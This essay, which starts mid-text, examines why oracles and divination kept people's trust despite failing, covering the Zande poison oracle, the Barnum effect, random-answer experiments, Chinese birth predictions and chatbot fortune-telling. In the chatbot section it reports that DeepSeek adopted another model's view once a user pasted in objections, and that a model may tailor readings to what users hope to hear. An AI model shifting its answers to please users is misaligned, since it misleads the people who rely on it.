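The king's oracle also gave the final verdict in legal disputes, with no appeal. It used the same poison as everyone else's, but it could declare a lower oracle's verdict false. This settled disagreements by rank, so people didn't have to ask why two good oracles had disagreed. Evans-Pritchard doubted that the oracle would have kept its prestige in a democratic community. Royal backing may have built up trust in the oracle, but that trust lasted for years without it. The British killed King Gbudwe in 1905 and government courts stopped treating the oracle as proof, yet Azande still trusted it two decades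 later.

### Ambiguity was not the protection

The questioner decided beforehand what a fowl's death would mean, so a death had only one reading. Some results were less clear. A very slow death might mean that a witch was interfering, and a bird that seemed to have survived sometimes died later, even after its owner had taken it home. But Evans-Pritchard says that people acted on a verdict only when it was unambiguous, so ambiguity cannot explain why they trusted this oracle.

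The Azande had another oracle that allowed unclear answers. They pushed branches from two different trees into a termite mound in the evening and checked the next morning which one the termites had eaten. If the termites had eaten some of both, they took this as a partial answer or said that the termites had just been hungry. They blamed witchcraft and broken taboos much less often than they did with the poison oracle. That makes sense, because people need fewer excuses when a result can mean "mostly yes" than when it has to mean yes or no.

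People also trusted the termites less, and took important termite verdicts to the poison oracle for confirmation. But a clear answer wasn't enough to give an oracle a high rank. The Azande also balanced one small stick on two others and checked in the morning whether the pile was still standing. The answer was just as plain, but men mostly left this oracle to women and children.

### Were the Azande irrational?

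Evans-Pritchard was sure that the oracle gave the Azande no information, but he didn't think they were stupid. He wrote that they reasoned excellently within their beliefs but could not reason against them, because they had "no other idiom in which to express their thoughts". *The Stability Of Beliefs* (Polanyi, 1952) and *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (Horton, 1967) both quote this passage.

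Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, tried to explain how a system of beliefs survives so much contrary evidence. He argued that objections arrive one at a time, and believers answer each one with other beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time. A dictionary is circular in the same way, because it defines every word with other words. The system also has extra explanations in reserve, such as the eight above.

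His most interesting idea is "suppressed nucleation". A rival theory needs many supporting observations before it looks plausible, but each observation seems pointless to someone who doesn't yet have the theory. Evans-Pritchard asked one man what would happen if he kept dosing a fowl that the oracle ought to spare. The man supposed that it would burst sooner or later, but didn't accept that the extra poison would kill it. A European would see this as an obvious experiment, but the Azande considered it a foolish waste of good poison.

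The anthropologist Robin Horton attributed the difference to whether people know of alternatives to their beliefs. In a "closed" society, people have no developed awareness that the world could be explained differently, so a challenge to their beliefs feels like a threat of chaos. In an "open" society, people know of rival theories and can try another. Horton also pointed out that scientists had rejected magic without testing it.

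The trouble with this account is that the Azande of the 1920s had met people who thought differently. European courts rejected their oracle, and Evans-Pritchard argued with them about it. Hearing about an alternative was evidently not enough to change their minds, as Polanyi's theory predicts. Later events also suggest that the belief didn't depend on any one procedure. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that the old poison oracle has since disappeared and that Azande speak of it with sorrow. They have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where it dies and how the body lies.

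The philosopher Peter Winch thought the comparison with science was a mistake. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) quotes his 1964 suggestion that Zande rites may "express an attitude to contingencies", as Christian prayers do, and need not be attempts to control events. Things may go wrong whatever a man does, and a rite can help him come to terms with that. *Witchcraft in Modern Africa* summarises Winch as holding that witchcraft is no more a theory of the natural world than divine providence is.

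This may well be true of some rites, but it fits the poison oracle badly. A man who asks whether his neighbour has slept with his wife wants to know a fact. People had died because of the oracle's answers about witchcraft, and the moon test makes little sense unless Azande thought that poison could give false answers. In the 1960s, Ernest Gellner criticised interpreters more generally for assuming that every strange belief must make sense in context. He argued that an anthropologist with enough charity can make any belief look reasonable, and will then miss cases where its incoherence is part of how the society works. The separate verdicts on a single death look like such a case, since vengeance went more smoothly when nobody compared them.

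Much of the later argument concerned a contradiction about witches rather than about the oracle. French (2011) describes it in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*. Azande believed that witches have a witchcraft substance in their bodies, which sons inherit from their fathers. The men of a clan are all related through the male line, so if one of them is a witch, all of them should be. Azande saw that this reasoning made sense but did not accept the conclusion.

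Some philosophers proposed that Azande used a different logic. Salmon and Triplett replied that ordinary logic was enough, because people who reject a conclusion can reject one of the premises. Some Azande did say that witchcraft substance could lie "cool" and inactive, or that only a witch's close relatives inherited it. Jennings objected that these were individuals' answers, not established doctrine. In practice people suspected only close relatives and did not pursue the theory.

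The philosopher Roy Sorensen has since argued that the puzzle is a sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you keep accepting that step, you end up calling a single grain a heap. Passing witchcraft from father to son also looks harmless at each step, but repeating it eventually makes the whole clan witches. Europeans have no agreed solution to the paradox, yet they use the word "heap" without worrying about it. On this reading, the Azande were irrational, but in a way that everyone is.

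I find that argument persuasive about inheritance, but it doesn't apply to the oracle, because the result isn't borderline when both chickens die and one was supposed to live.

### Blaming the equipment

Scientists also blame the equipment, and they are often right. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed subatomic particles called neutrinos arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most physicists suspected a measurement error rather than a flaw in Einstein's theory. Their attitude then resembled that of a Zande who was sure that something had happened to the poison.

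The difference was that the team could test their explanation, and it could have turned out to be wrong. They found a loose fibre-optic cable, which they could examine without measuring any neutrinos, and worked out how far it had thrown off the timing. After they fixed the fault, neutrinos arrived no faster than light, as the explanation predicted.

Some of the Zande explanations partly meet this standard. People could try a doubtful packet of poison on more fowls, and they could find out whether the operator had eaten fish. The witchcraft explanation meets it much less well, because the usual sign that a witch had interfered was the same contradiction that needed explaining. Azande sometimes checked by asking the poison whether witchcraft was troubling it, but this relied on the same oracle whose reliability was in doubt.

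Counting the contradictions would have tested these explanations more fairly. If impure people and witches caused the contradictions, careful consultations should have produced fewer of them. Princes' staff guarded the poison with special care, so their double tests should have failed much less than half the time. Azande did consider princes' oracles more reliable, partly because of how things turned out and partly because of the verdicts of the king's oracle, but Evans-Pritchard mentions no tally. He says that they explained each contradiction separately and never generalised from them. Any one of those explanations might have been reasonable, but all of them together are much harder to defend when the oracle keeps failing double tests as often as a coin would.

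Polanyi would warn against turning this into a strict rule, since he held that scientists have no definite procedure for deciding when the evidence has refuted a theory. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Both proposals were meant to save Newton's theory, and nobody could have told from their form alone which was the excuse. But astronomers could predict where each planet should be, and the repeated failure to find Vulcan counted against it.

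## How the person asking makes an answer fit

Azande needed excuses when their oracle plainly failed, but often nobody notices a failure because the person who asked has already found a meaning that fits. Psychologists have studied this mainly with personality descriptions. People tend to accept a general description as an accurate account of themselves even when it would suit almost anyone, a tendency called the Barnum effect.

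### One description for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) recalls meeting a night-club graphologist who claimed his work was scientific because his clients agreed with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement without looking at anyone's handwriting, and he then showed this with his own class.

Forer's 39 introductory psychology students filled in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and secret ambitions of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a news-stand astrology book. A quiz that day gave him an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so they couldn't compare sketches.

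The students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. All but one gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5. Even the harshest critic, who accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

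The students didn't accept every statement. Of the 39, 38 accepted that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Most of the statements they accepted were probably true. One described the reader as sociable at times and reserved at others, which is hard to deny. But they were wrong to treat a true description as evidence that the questionnaire could tell one student from another. Like a forecast that gives a 30% chance of a failed harvest every year, the sketch could be right about nearly everyone and still have no resolution.

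Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. Sixteen had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so, and nobody remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. If he was right, people who have seen through an oracle may also underestimate how much it once impressed them.

### What makes a general description convincing

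*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the experiments that followed, most of which used Forer's method with different tests. According to the Center for Inquiry (1991), a sceptics' organisation, the effect also appears when the supposed source is palmistry or Tarot cards.

People were clearly more willing to accept a description when told it was specifically for them rather than true of people in general, although a couple of studies found no significant difference. They also clearly accepted flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones, but were more willing to accept unflattering ones when the person delivering them had high status.

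The supposed involvement of a computer made no clear difference. In one experiment, researchers expected its prestige to make unflattering feedback more acceptable, and it didn't. (These were printouts from the 1970s and 1980s, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that holds a conversation.)

Dickson and Kelly object to calling the participants gullible. People accept many of the statements because the statements fit, and because they have nothing to compare them with. When researchers asked students directly whether a general description captured them as unique individuals, the students recognised that it would also fit their classmates. In another experiment, students rated a general description as more accurate than their real test results, but less individual. Asking students only whether a description is accurate therefore doesn't show whether they think it is specific to them.

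The question is also risky for the adviser. Clients may praise a psychologist more for general statements than for specific, accurate ones, and a psychologist who relies on that praise will learn to write more general statements.

### A counsellor who answered at random

A general description works because it fits many people, but people can also find meaning in a clear answer that has no connection with their question. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel offered American students counselling over an intercom. Each student explained a problem, asked yes-or-no questions, and commented on each reply. Garfinkel had fixed the replies beforehand in a random order, and every student got the same sequence.

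One Jewish student asked whether he should keep dating a non-Jewish girl despite his family's disapproval. The answer was no. He supposed that the counsellor expected his father to become more hostile, or that an outsider could see things he couldn't. He then asked whether he should discuss it further with his father, and the answer was yes. Both answers were random, but he took them to reflect the counsellor's view of his family.

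A physics student had more trouble. He asked whether he should change his subject, and the counsellor said no. Eight questions later, he asked whether he would get a degree, and the counsellor said no again. He then asked what he should do, and whether the counsellor was still there.

The two replies don't contradict each other, since the student could have stayed in physics and failed. Zeitlyn points out that the student had added his own assumption that there would be no point in staying in physics unless he was going to graduate. So he had taken the first "no" as a promise of a degree.

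When replies contradicted each other, students decided the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or didn't know enough about the problem. They also blamed their own phrasing, or waited for a later reply to explain an earlier one. Some wondered whether the answers were random, but they didn't test the idea, and the suspicion faded if the next replies made sense. Those who stayed suspicious didn't want to go on.

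The people asking could easily have tested the replies with questions whose answers they already knew, as Croesus did with his tortoise. With ten such yes-or-no questions, the chance that random replies would all be correct is less than one in a thousand.

### Asking the spider a better question

Zeitlyn uses Garfinkel's experiment to explain a form of divination that uses spiders, practiced among the Mambila of Cameroon. The diviner lays marked leaves over the hole of a spider's burrow and covers it with an upturned pot, which also encloses a stick and a stone. He asks a question with two possible answers, one for the stick and one for the stone, and taps the pot. The spider comes out and disturbs the leaves, and about twenty minutes later the diviner reads the answer from their position. Unintelligible results are possible but rare.

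In January 1987, Zeitlyn recorded a six-hour session with 42 questions. A man called Wong, whose daughter had malaria, wanted to know whether witchcraft had caused it and whether a ritual oath would be enough to protect her from another attack. He and an experienced diviner, Bi, consulted two spiders.

One reply was in favour of the oath. When the men asked again, the answer was that the oath would not end the problem. They took this as a sign of witchcraft and asked whether the witch was a man or a woman. The answer was a woman, which reminded them of a long quarrel over a field between Wong's wife and one of his female relatives. People often took the oath in such disputes, so it seemed suitable after all. Then they checked the other pot, where an earlier question about the oath had also come out as "no". They thought somebody might have buried harmful substances that the oath couldn't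 reach. They asked about this in two ways, and both times the answer was that the oath would do. The men accepted this and ignored the earlier replies.

In ordinary conversation, people often reject a question instead of answering it. Someone who hears "Shall we go to the pub?" may reply, "Have you looked in your diary?" Zeitlyn argues that Mambila diviners understood contradictions in the same way, as a prompt to consider something they had missed. They therefore didn't think the oracle had failed, whereas the Zande used secondary elaborations to explain their oracle's failures.

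This makes random answers very hard to detect. Of the five replies about the oath, three were in favour and two against, which is the split five coin tosses produce most often. Two matching answers in a row are also weak evidence, because a coin takes only three tosses on average to land the same way twice in a row.

Zeitlyn rejects the cynical view that the men would have kept asking until they got the oath, the standard remedy, because this view ignores how carefully they reasoned. He is probably right that they were sincere, but careful reasoning about random answers can't show what made a child ill.

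### Hints that people can disown

When an audience is present, leaving the client to supply the meaning also protects the speaker. In *The Superabundance of Understanding*, Werbner (1973) points to Evans-Pritchard's account of Zande witchfinders, hired specialists who danced in public and then spoke in broken sentences in a dreamy, distant voice. A client who already had a suspect in mind could fill in the gaps, while everyone else had to guess. If anyone objected, the witchfinder or the client could deny that an accusation was intended, although the hint had already damaged an enemy's reputation. Here the ambiguity protected both of them from responsibility for an accusation rather than for a failed prediction.

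Among the Kalanga of Botswana, whom Werbner studied first-hand, the diviner at a household consultation is a neighbour or relative who already knows the family's troubles. Diviners told him openly that they spoke indirectly. The client, not the diviner, shakes and throws four two-sided pieces of ivory or wood, which can land in 16 ways, each with its own name and associations. At one session, a throw called Tagging After raised an awkward suspicion. The diviner played it down by pointing out that a group of related throws had not come up. A session usually has no more than seven throws, so at least nine of the 16 results will usually be missing, and a diviner who wants to dismiss a suspicion can choose which of them to mention.

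### Fortune-telling with chatbots

A chatbot can write text as general as Forer's sketch, and it can also give a different answer each time. *Divination by Prompt* draws on 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, mostly about the model DeepSeek in early 2025, and on interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners.

People rarely asked abstract spiritual questions. General fortune readings were the largest topic, with about 6,300 comments, followed by romance (3,400) and by jobs, study and exams (3,200). Video game players asked for the exact minute to buy a random prize draw, and some pet owners asked whether a dead animal had been reincarnated.

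About 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Sceptics are less likely to join these discussions, so the figures don't measure belief among users in general.

Believers usually justified calling a reading "accurate" by matching it to their lives. One was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested finance and social media as careers, because she was studying financial management and ran social media for a student council. In an interview, a woman described how her boyfriend drew Tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had picked up a traffic fine that day. Sometimes the answer was that he hadn't, and sometimes that the police had probably seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket. Both answers fit any day without a fine, which is most days. He also got some definite predictions of a fine, which could have turned out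 wrong. The couple remembered the answers as almost always right.

The researchers attribute such impressions to the Barnum effect and to people remembering hits better than misses, though they didn't test this experimentally. The Barnum effect poorly explains the most striking cases, such as the user who said DeepSeek knew about a change of school in fourth grade. A lucky guess is more plausible, since a model that makes specific guesses for thousands of people will be right about some.

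Users also put a lot of work into their prompts. A typical template tells the model to act as a top master of *Bazi*, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. On most topics, users asked for or shared prompts in 10% to 25% of comments. In a discussion about lottery predictions, when one user complained of vague results, another advised correcting the model until they improved. Like the Mambila diviners, they took a bad answer as a reason to ask a better question. But unlike the diviners' spider, a chatbot can pick up from the new wording what the user hopes to hear, and respond to it.

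Some users ask for another reading when they dislike the first. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people and studied 1,842 posts. One business owner said he made the chatbot repeat a reading until he was happy with it. If each attempt has an even chance of pleasing him, he has a 94% chance of getting a reading he likes within four tries.

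### Which checks could catch an empty answer?

Many users do check what they get, and some of their methods are better than others.

| Check | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new chat | Answers that change at random | A description general enough to fit every time |
| Ask another model | One model's peculiar answer | An idea both models learned from the same tradition |
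| Compare the reading with your life | Statements that are plainly false | Statements that are true of nearly everyone |
| Recalculate the birth chart | Mistakes in the chart | A correct chart that predicts nothing |
| Wait for a dated event | A failed prediction | A lucky guess |

Asking again would have exposed Garfinkel's counsellor but not Forer's sketch, which was the same every time. Some Xiaohongshu users became suspicious when they asked again, and one reported getting three different answers from three tries.

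Comparing models has a similar weakness. One user found that DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini roughly agreed on the big picture and concluded that the reading should be accurate. But models that have learned the same rules of *Bazi* could agree without any of them being right about the future. Another user pasted Gemini's objections into DeepSeek, which then adopted Gemini's view, and decided that Gemini knew more. The change may only show that DeepSeek's answers shift easily when a user challenges them.

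Users who knew *Bazi* noticed that DeepSeek sometimes drew up the birth chart wrongly, but they blamed the model and kept their faith in *Bazi*. The simplest and most informative complaint was that DeepSeek had predicted someone would get a job offer by 7 April, and by 8 April it hadn't come.

The Barnum research suggests a better way to check a description. Dickson and Kelly report an experiment in which students received their real personality profile together with its opposite, and senior and graduate students could reliably choose their own. A chatbot user could ask for readings for five people's birth dates, including their own, have a friend remove the names and dates, and try to pick out their own reading. One correct choice could be luck, but if the readings were empty and all five people tried this, they would all choose correctly only about once in 3,000 attempts. The test works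 only if the chatbot has been given nothing about them except their birth dates. Otherwise, it could repeat what they had told it.

### Finding out what you want

A defender of divination might reply that an answer can be useful without containing information, because working out what it means helps people discover what they want. Ling and colleagues come close to this when they describe the chatbot as a "reflective mirror" in which shy or anxious users can explore feelings they wouldn't show a human fortune-teller. The older cases also offer some support. Garfinkel's student began to think about how his father felt, and the spider's contradictions led Wong to consider a quarrel in his own family. Someone who rejects three readings and accepts the fourth could learn which outcome they were hoping for.

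But they have to notice that the preference was theirs. One user consulted a chatbot after making a decision and went back to it for confirmation whenever they had doubts. People may also change how they see themselves to match a description. In an experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, people who read an astrological profile describing them as dominant and fond of change later rated themselves higher on those traits than people whose profile had described the opposite. Dickson and Kelly note that nobody knows whether the participants' behaviour changed too.

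*Divination by Prompt* argues that divination helps people psychologically only because they at least partly believe the answers. That seems too strong, since one of its own interviewees, who was preparing for an entrance exam, said the readings made her less anxious even though she didn't believe them. Self-discovery needs even less belief, because a coin toss can make someone realise which side they wanted.

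Ling and colleagues suggest that after an unwelcome reading, a chatbot could ask users how the reading relates to their current worries and what they could do to change the outcome. That would help people reflect without encouraging them to keep trying for a better fortune. This approach is reasonable for a question like whether to stay in a relationship, but Wong could not have learned how to keep his daughter well from knowing what he wanted.

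## Why failures did not add up: impartial procedure, retold successes, social use

Diviners in many societies gave answers that could be clearly wrong, such as "it will be a boy." Almost any reader can make a personality sketch fit, but parents can't reinterpret that prediction if they have a girl. If the diviners' methods were worthless, about half of these clear answers must have been wrong. People still trusted diviners, partly because of how the diviners reached their verdicts and partly because of which verdicts people talked about afterwards.

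### Why a mechanical verdict looks honest

Suppose a woman in a small village falls ill, and a neighbour tells her that her sister-in-law has bewitched her. If he is in a dispute with the sister-in-law over a field, his accusation is weak evidence, because he might have made it anyway. Divination with pebbles avoids this suspicion because the pebbles have no stake in the dispute.

Hong credits the anthropologist Emily Ahern with the idea that successful divination methods include a randomising device, which convinces onlookers that nobody has improperly influenced the result. In Taiwan, for example, worshippers throw a pair of blocks that come up "yes" about half the time, and they typically want three yeses in a row. About one proposal in eight will pass by chance alone, so a family that asks about eight remedies can expect one to pass, on average, even if none of them works.

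The anthropologist Pascal Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, uses a broader term, ostensive detachment, for any visible demonstration that diviners are not the source of what they say. It covers dice, poisoned chickens and people who speak for a spirit. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes mediums' messages as coming from their mouths but not originating with them, which is what the Greeks believed about the Pythia. Boyer argues that this detachment makes listeners less likely to think that somebody's interests shaped the verdict. This matters most when the answer will seriously harm someone, as when a village wants to know who caused a misfortune.

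A medium's message might still come from a dishonest spirit. Matthews, in *Comparative Perspectives on Divination and Ontology*, contrasts systems that attribute verdicts to gods or spirits, who may deceive, with systems that calculate them from fixed principles. An astrologer can get the arithmetic of a horoscope wrong, but there is no god or spirit behind the answer who could lie.

Clients took precautions of their own. The Gisu of Uganda preferred distant diviners who would not have heard the local gossip. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, a family head investigating a death could collect a scrap of cloth or a string of beads from every woman in the village and send them to a diviner. The diviner returned only the item belonging to the woman he found guilty, and she had to identify it as hers. She could demand a second diviner, who might clear her. If he didn't, her husband sent her back to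 her family and asked to dissolve the marriage.

An informant has to be knowledgeable as well as honest, though, and a fair coin carries no information about who is a witch. An oracle's detachment removes one reason to distrust it, but people also need a reason to think it can give the right answer. That reason is usually a belief that a god controls how the blocks fall, or that everything in the universe is connected and almost anything can be a sign. So Boyer's theory better explains why people would prefer an oracle to a neighbour with a stake in the outcome than why they thought the oracle could answer at all.

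Impartiality can also be faked. A planet's position looks like an impartial sign because no courtier can change it, but a courtier can lie about it. In 7 BC somebody at the Chinese court reported that Mars had come close to the star Antares, a terrible omen for a ruler, and the emperor forced his chancellor to kill himself to take responsibility. Modern calculations show that Mars could not have been near Antares that year.

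### The failures that nobody retold

Predictions of a baby's sex are a good way to find out what happened to diviners' mistakes, because a guess will be wrong about half the time.

A Chinese mathematics book from around the third to fifth century AD gives one such method for predicting a baby's sex. It starts with 49, adds the months of pregnancy, subtracts the mother's age, and then takes away 1, 2, 3 and so on for as long as the total allows. An odd remainder means a boy and an even one a girl. For a woman of 29 who is nine months pregnant, 49 + 9 − 29 makes 29, and taking away the numbers from 1 to 7 leaves 1, so the method predicts a boy. Two months earlier, the same calculation would have left 6, predicting a girl.

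In *The psychology and social dynamics of fetal sex prognostication in China*, Hong and Zinin found 114 predictions in oracle-bone inscriptions, official histories, encyclopedias and local gazetteers. Over half were based on dreams. According to the texts, more than 90% came true.

Hong and Zinin calculate that about 90% of the failures must be missing or disguised as successes. That figure fits if writers simply left failures out. If 100 predictions came true and 100 failed, a record containing all the successes and only 11 of the failures would look 90% accurate. Writers who turned failures into successes would have needed to alter only 80 of the 100. They could also easily have invented a dream after the birth. Even the few recorded failures are doubtful. In two of them, a woman dreamed of the moon, normally a sign of a girl, and gave birth to a future emperor. Hong and Zinin counted these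 predictions as wrong, but the original writers treated the dreams as meaningful.

Only educated people could read these books, so the books aren't evidence of what most Chinese people heard. But the Nuosu, a farming people in south-west China, few of whom can read, also reported a success rate of about 90% when Hong asked them to recall predictions of a baby's sex.

A method can seem more accurate than it is even if nobody lies about its results. Suppose it is right half the time, and people retell its successes nine times as often as its failures. Out of 100 predictions, they might retell 45 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures. Someone who hears only those 50 stories could conclude that the method is 90% accurate.

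Personal experience is usually too limited to correct this. Suppose a woman has seen ten predictions herself, five of them right, and has heard 30 stories, 27 of them about successes. If she gives every case equal weight, she counts 32 successes out of 40, or 80%. If she knew how large the bias was, she could correct for it by counting each story of a failure nine times, so that the three failures balanced the 27 successes.

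Some Chinese scholars noticed the problem. In the twelfth century, Lü Zuqian discussed a famous chronicle full of spectacular divinations. He thought people had made perhaps tens of thousands of divinations in the 222 years it covered, yet it recorded only tens of successful ones. The failures, he wrote, had not survived to be recorded. Five centuries later, Xiong Bolong complained that diviners talked about the predictions that came true and kept quiet about the rest. But such critics were a minority. Some diviners with perfect records stayed famous for centuries, though those records would have looked suspicious if most readers had allowed for missing failures.

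The bias could even support contradictory rules. The *Classic of Poetry*, one of the most respected Chinese books, says that dreams of bears mean sons and dreams of snakes mean daughters. An eighteenth-century gazetteer from Jianning county reports that a local diviner took snakes to mean sons, and that this rule was right eight or nine times in ten.

How people judge a success rate also depends on what they compare it with. Many Nuosu with little schooling told Hong that a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of half of all babies is mediocre to good, and did not realise that guessing would do as well. And when many methods are in use, some will do well by luck. If 20 useless methods each get five tries at a question with even odds, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will be right every time.

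### How doubtful people can spread belief

Besides hearing each other's stories, people see their neighbours paying diviners and may conclude that the neighbours have good reason to. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) used a computer simulation to study how this inference affects belief over generations.

Each simulated person has two numbers, α for evidence that a method works and β for evidence that it doesn't. Their average estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β), so someone with 3 and 1 thinks it works 75% of the time. The two numbers also determine how unsure the person is. For each decision about whether to use the method, the program draws a success rate *p* from the range the person considers possible. The person uses the method if *p* times the benefit is greater than the cost. Members of the next generation start afresh, learn from what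 some of the previous generation did and reported, and then add their own experience.

People who consult a diviner don't necessarily expect the diviner to succeed. If a cure is worth ten times the fee, it makes sense to pay even if you think the chance of success is only 15%. Onlookers may take the payment as a sign of confidence, so people who are merely trying their luck can convince others that the diviner is reliable.

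In the simulation, the method worked 10% of the time. When people started with no particular expectation, their average estimate settled at 11%. When every generation started with a strong expectation in the method's favour, it settled at 34%, because each new generation brought the expectation back. Hiding failures also raised the estimates. Watching other people had a smaller effect and didn't always raise them. With a benefit ten times the cost, the average estimate was 14.5%, but with a benefit only five times the cost, it was about 9%, slightly below the true rate. At the lower benefit, few people thought the method was worth using, and onlookers counted their reluctance as evidence against it.

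The simulation shows that these processes can inflate belief, but the amount depends on settings the researchers chose. They also did fieldwork among the Yi, the wider group to which the Nuosu belong, and asked 47 adults how often divination and magic work. The average answer was 64%, and only 9% said "never". The 64% may be a fair count of how often people got better rather than an inflated figure, because most consultations there are about illness or misfortune, and many sick people recover whatever sacrifice the diviner prescribes.

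### Verdicts that help even when they are wrong

Some uses of an oracle don't require a correct answer. The anthropologist George Park gives the example of choosing a site for a house. This also meant deciding whether to stay near one's relatives, and moving away could offend them. If the diviner chose the site, people could move away without admitting that they wanted to.

Hunters can share responsibility in the same way. The anthropology blog CASTAC cites a 1957 study by Omar Khayyam Moore of hunters who used the burn marks on an animal's shoulder blade to decide where to go, so the decision was not purely anyone's personal choice. Moore thought this might also bring in more meat, because hunters who keep returning to places where they have had luck become predictable, and the game learns to avoid them. If he was right, the bone helped because it carried no information about where the animals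 were.

In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer accuses modern politicians of using a similar trick to avoid blame and argument. They say they are only following the science, as though the decision were not theirs.

A verdict can also help people agree. Boyer calls it a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. When a village is divided over who caused a death, almost everyone may prefer an agreed answer to a long quarrel. In *Truth-making institutions*, Mercier and Boyer group divination with oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, which all establish an officially accepted version of events. Boyer says that almost all of the participants lose very little by agreeing; the exception is the person whom the oracle blames.

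The economist Peter Leeson has argued that oracles are a cheap way to settle petty disputes. A simple game shows how a random verdict can do this. Two neighbours both claim a stray goat worth 4 to either of them. If both insist, they start a feud and each loses 6. If both give way, they sell the goat and share the money.

| | Neighbour insists | Neighbour gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **You insist** | You −6, neighbour −6 | You 4, neighbour 0 |
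| **You give way** | You 0, neighbour 4 | You 2, neighbour 2 |

Without an oracle, each may gamble that the other will give way. If each insists a quarter of the time, neither can do better by insisting more or less often, and each gains 1.5 on average. If they instead follow an oracle that is equally likely to name either of them, each gains 2 on average and they never feud. The loser has no reason to defy the verdict, because the winner is going to insist, and if the loser insists too, the loser's payoff falls from 0 to −6.

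A coin would give the same result, but a loser who believes in the oracle is less likely to bear a grudge. This argument works only if both sides accept the same verdict, so it fits Zande legal disputes, where the king's oracle had the last word, much better than Zande vengeance, where each family consulted its own oracle and kept the answer to itself.

### Did clients want the truth?

The anthropologist Martin Holbraad, who has written about diviners in Cuba, thinks it is a mistake to see divination as a source of information. If it is one, he argues, it is "an astonishingly bad one". In his view, a Cuban diviner's verdict changes how clients understand their own situation. It isn't mainly a description of the world, so facts can't disprove it in the ordinary way.

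Hong replies that a practice can be bad at something and still be an attempt to do it. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, usually with no benefit or with harm, but they were still trying to cure them.

He also has evidence that clients cared about accuracy. Of 76 villagers he and Henrich interviewed in south-west China, 96% said that some diviners were better than others, and people compared asking a second diviner to asking a second doctor. Their later study, *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich 2025), describes practitioners who evaluate outcomes and refine their methods. A Gisu schoolboy in Uganda tested his diviner, who suggested ancestors, then ghosts, then a witch, and tried several women's names. The boy rejected every suggestion. He later admitted that he had suspected witchcraft all along and that one of the names was plausible,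 but he had wanted the diviner to tell him without help.

Greek and Chinese generals repeated their divinations before battle. Raphals points out that a general who only wanted to raise morale should have stopped as soon as he got a good sign. Some repetition is less impressive. When a Yi diviner has named an animal to sacrifice for a sick person, a doubtful client may ask a second diviner to check the advice by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are bad, the client goes through the whole procedure again until a good sign appears, so the check can only end in approval.

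Part of the disagreement may come from asking different people. *Divination and Ontologies* points out that clients can consult a diviner without sharing the diviner's theory of reality. For example, a Cuban diviner may hold that his verdicts can't be false, while his client only wants to know who is making her ill.

Hong's best argument is that the social uses depend on belief in the answers. In eighteenth-century China, the Yongzheng Emperor faced accusations that he had stolen the throne. When the muddy Yellow River ran unusually clear, he announced that his dead father was showing approval from the other world. Nobody knows whether he believed it, but the announcement would have been pointless if his audience had thought that rivers had no connection with emperors. Similarly, in Park's house-site example, a brother who thinks the diviner's verdict means nothing will still take the move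 personally.

### What weakened oracles

Excuses slow the loss of belief, but they shouldn't stop it completely. Hong takes this point from the psychologist Samuel Gershman, who showed that it can be rational to blame a failure on something other than the theory you are testing, as astronomers did with the orbit of Uranus. Even if most of the blame goes elsewhere, the theory should lose a little credibility with each failure.

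That loss can be extremely small. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that an oracle works, when it is really right half the time. If she expects a working oracle to be right 90% of the time, three successes and three failures should reduce her confidence to 47%. But if she thinks that witches and broken taboos spoil so many consultations that even a working oracle is right only 55% of the time, she should still be 87% sure after 100 successes and 100 failures.

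A single dramatic failure can do more damage, but most oracles never risked one. In the 1840s, the American followers of William Miller expected the world to end on a particular day. When it didn't, many left the movement, although others reinterpreted the prophecy and later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

Criticism alone did not end divination either. Cicero in Rome and Xunzi in China attacked it more than two thousand years ago, and people kept practising it for many centuries afterwards. Hong thinks the decisive change was in what people believed about causes. People who believe that all things are connected can take seriously the idea that holes in a chicken's thigh bone show why someone is ill, while people who expect a physical link between cause and effect will dismiss it without asking how often the diviner has been right.

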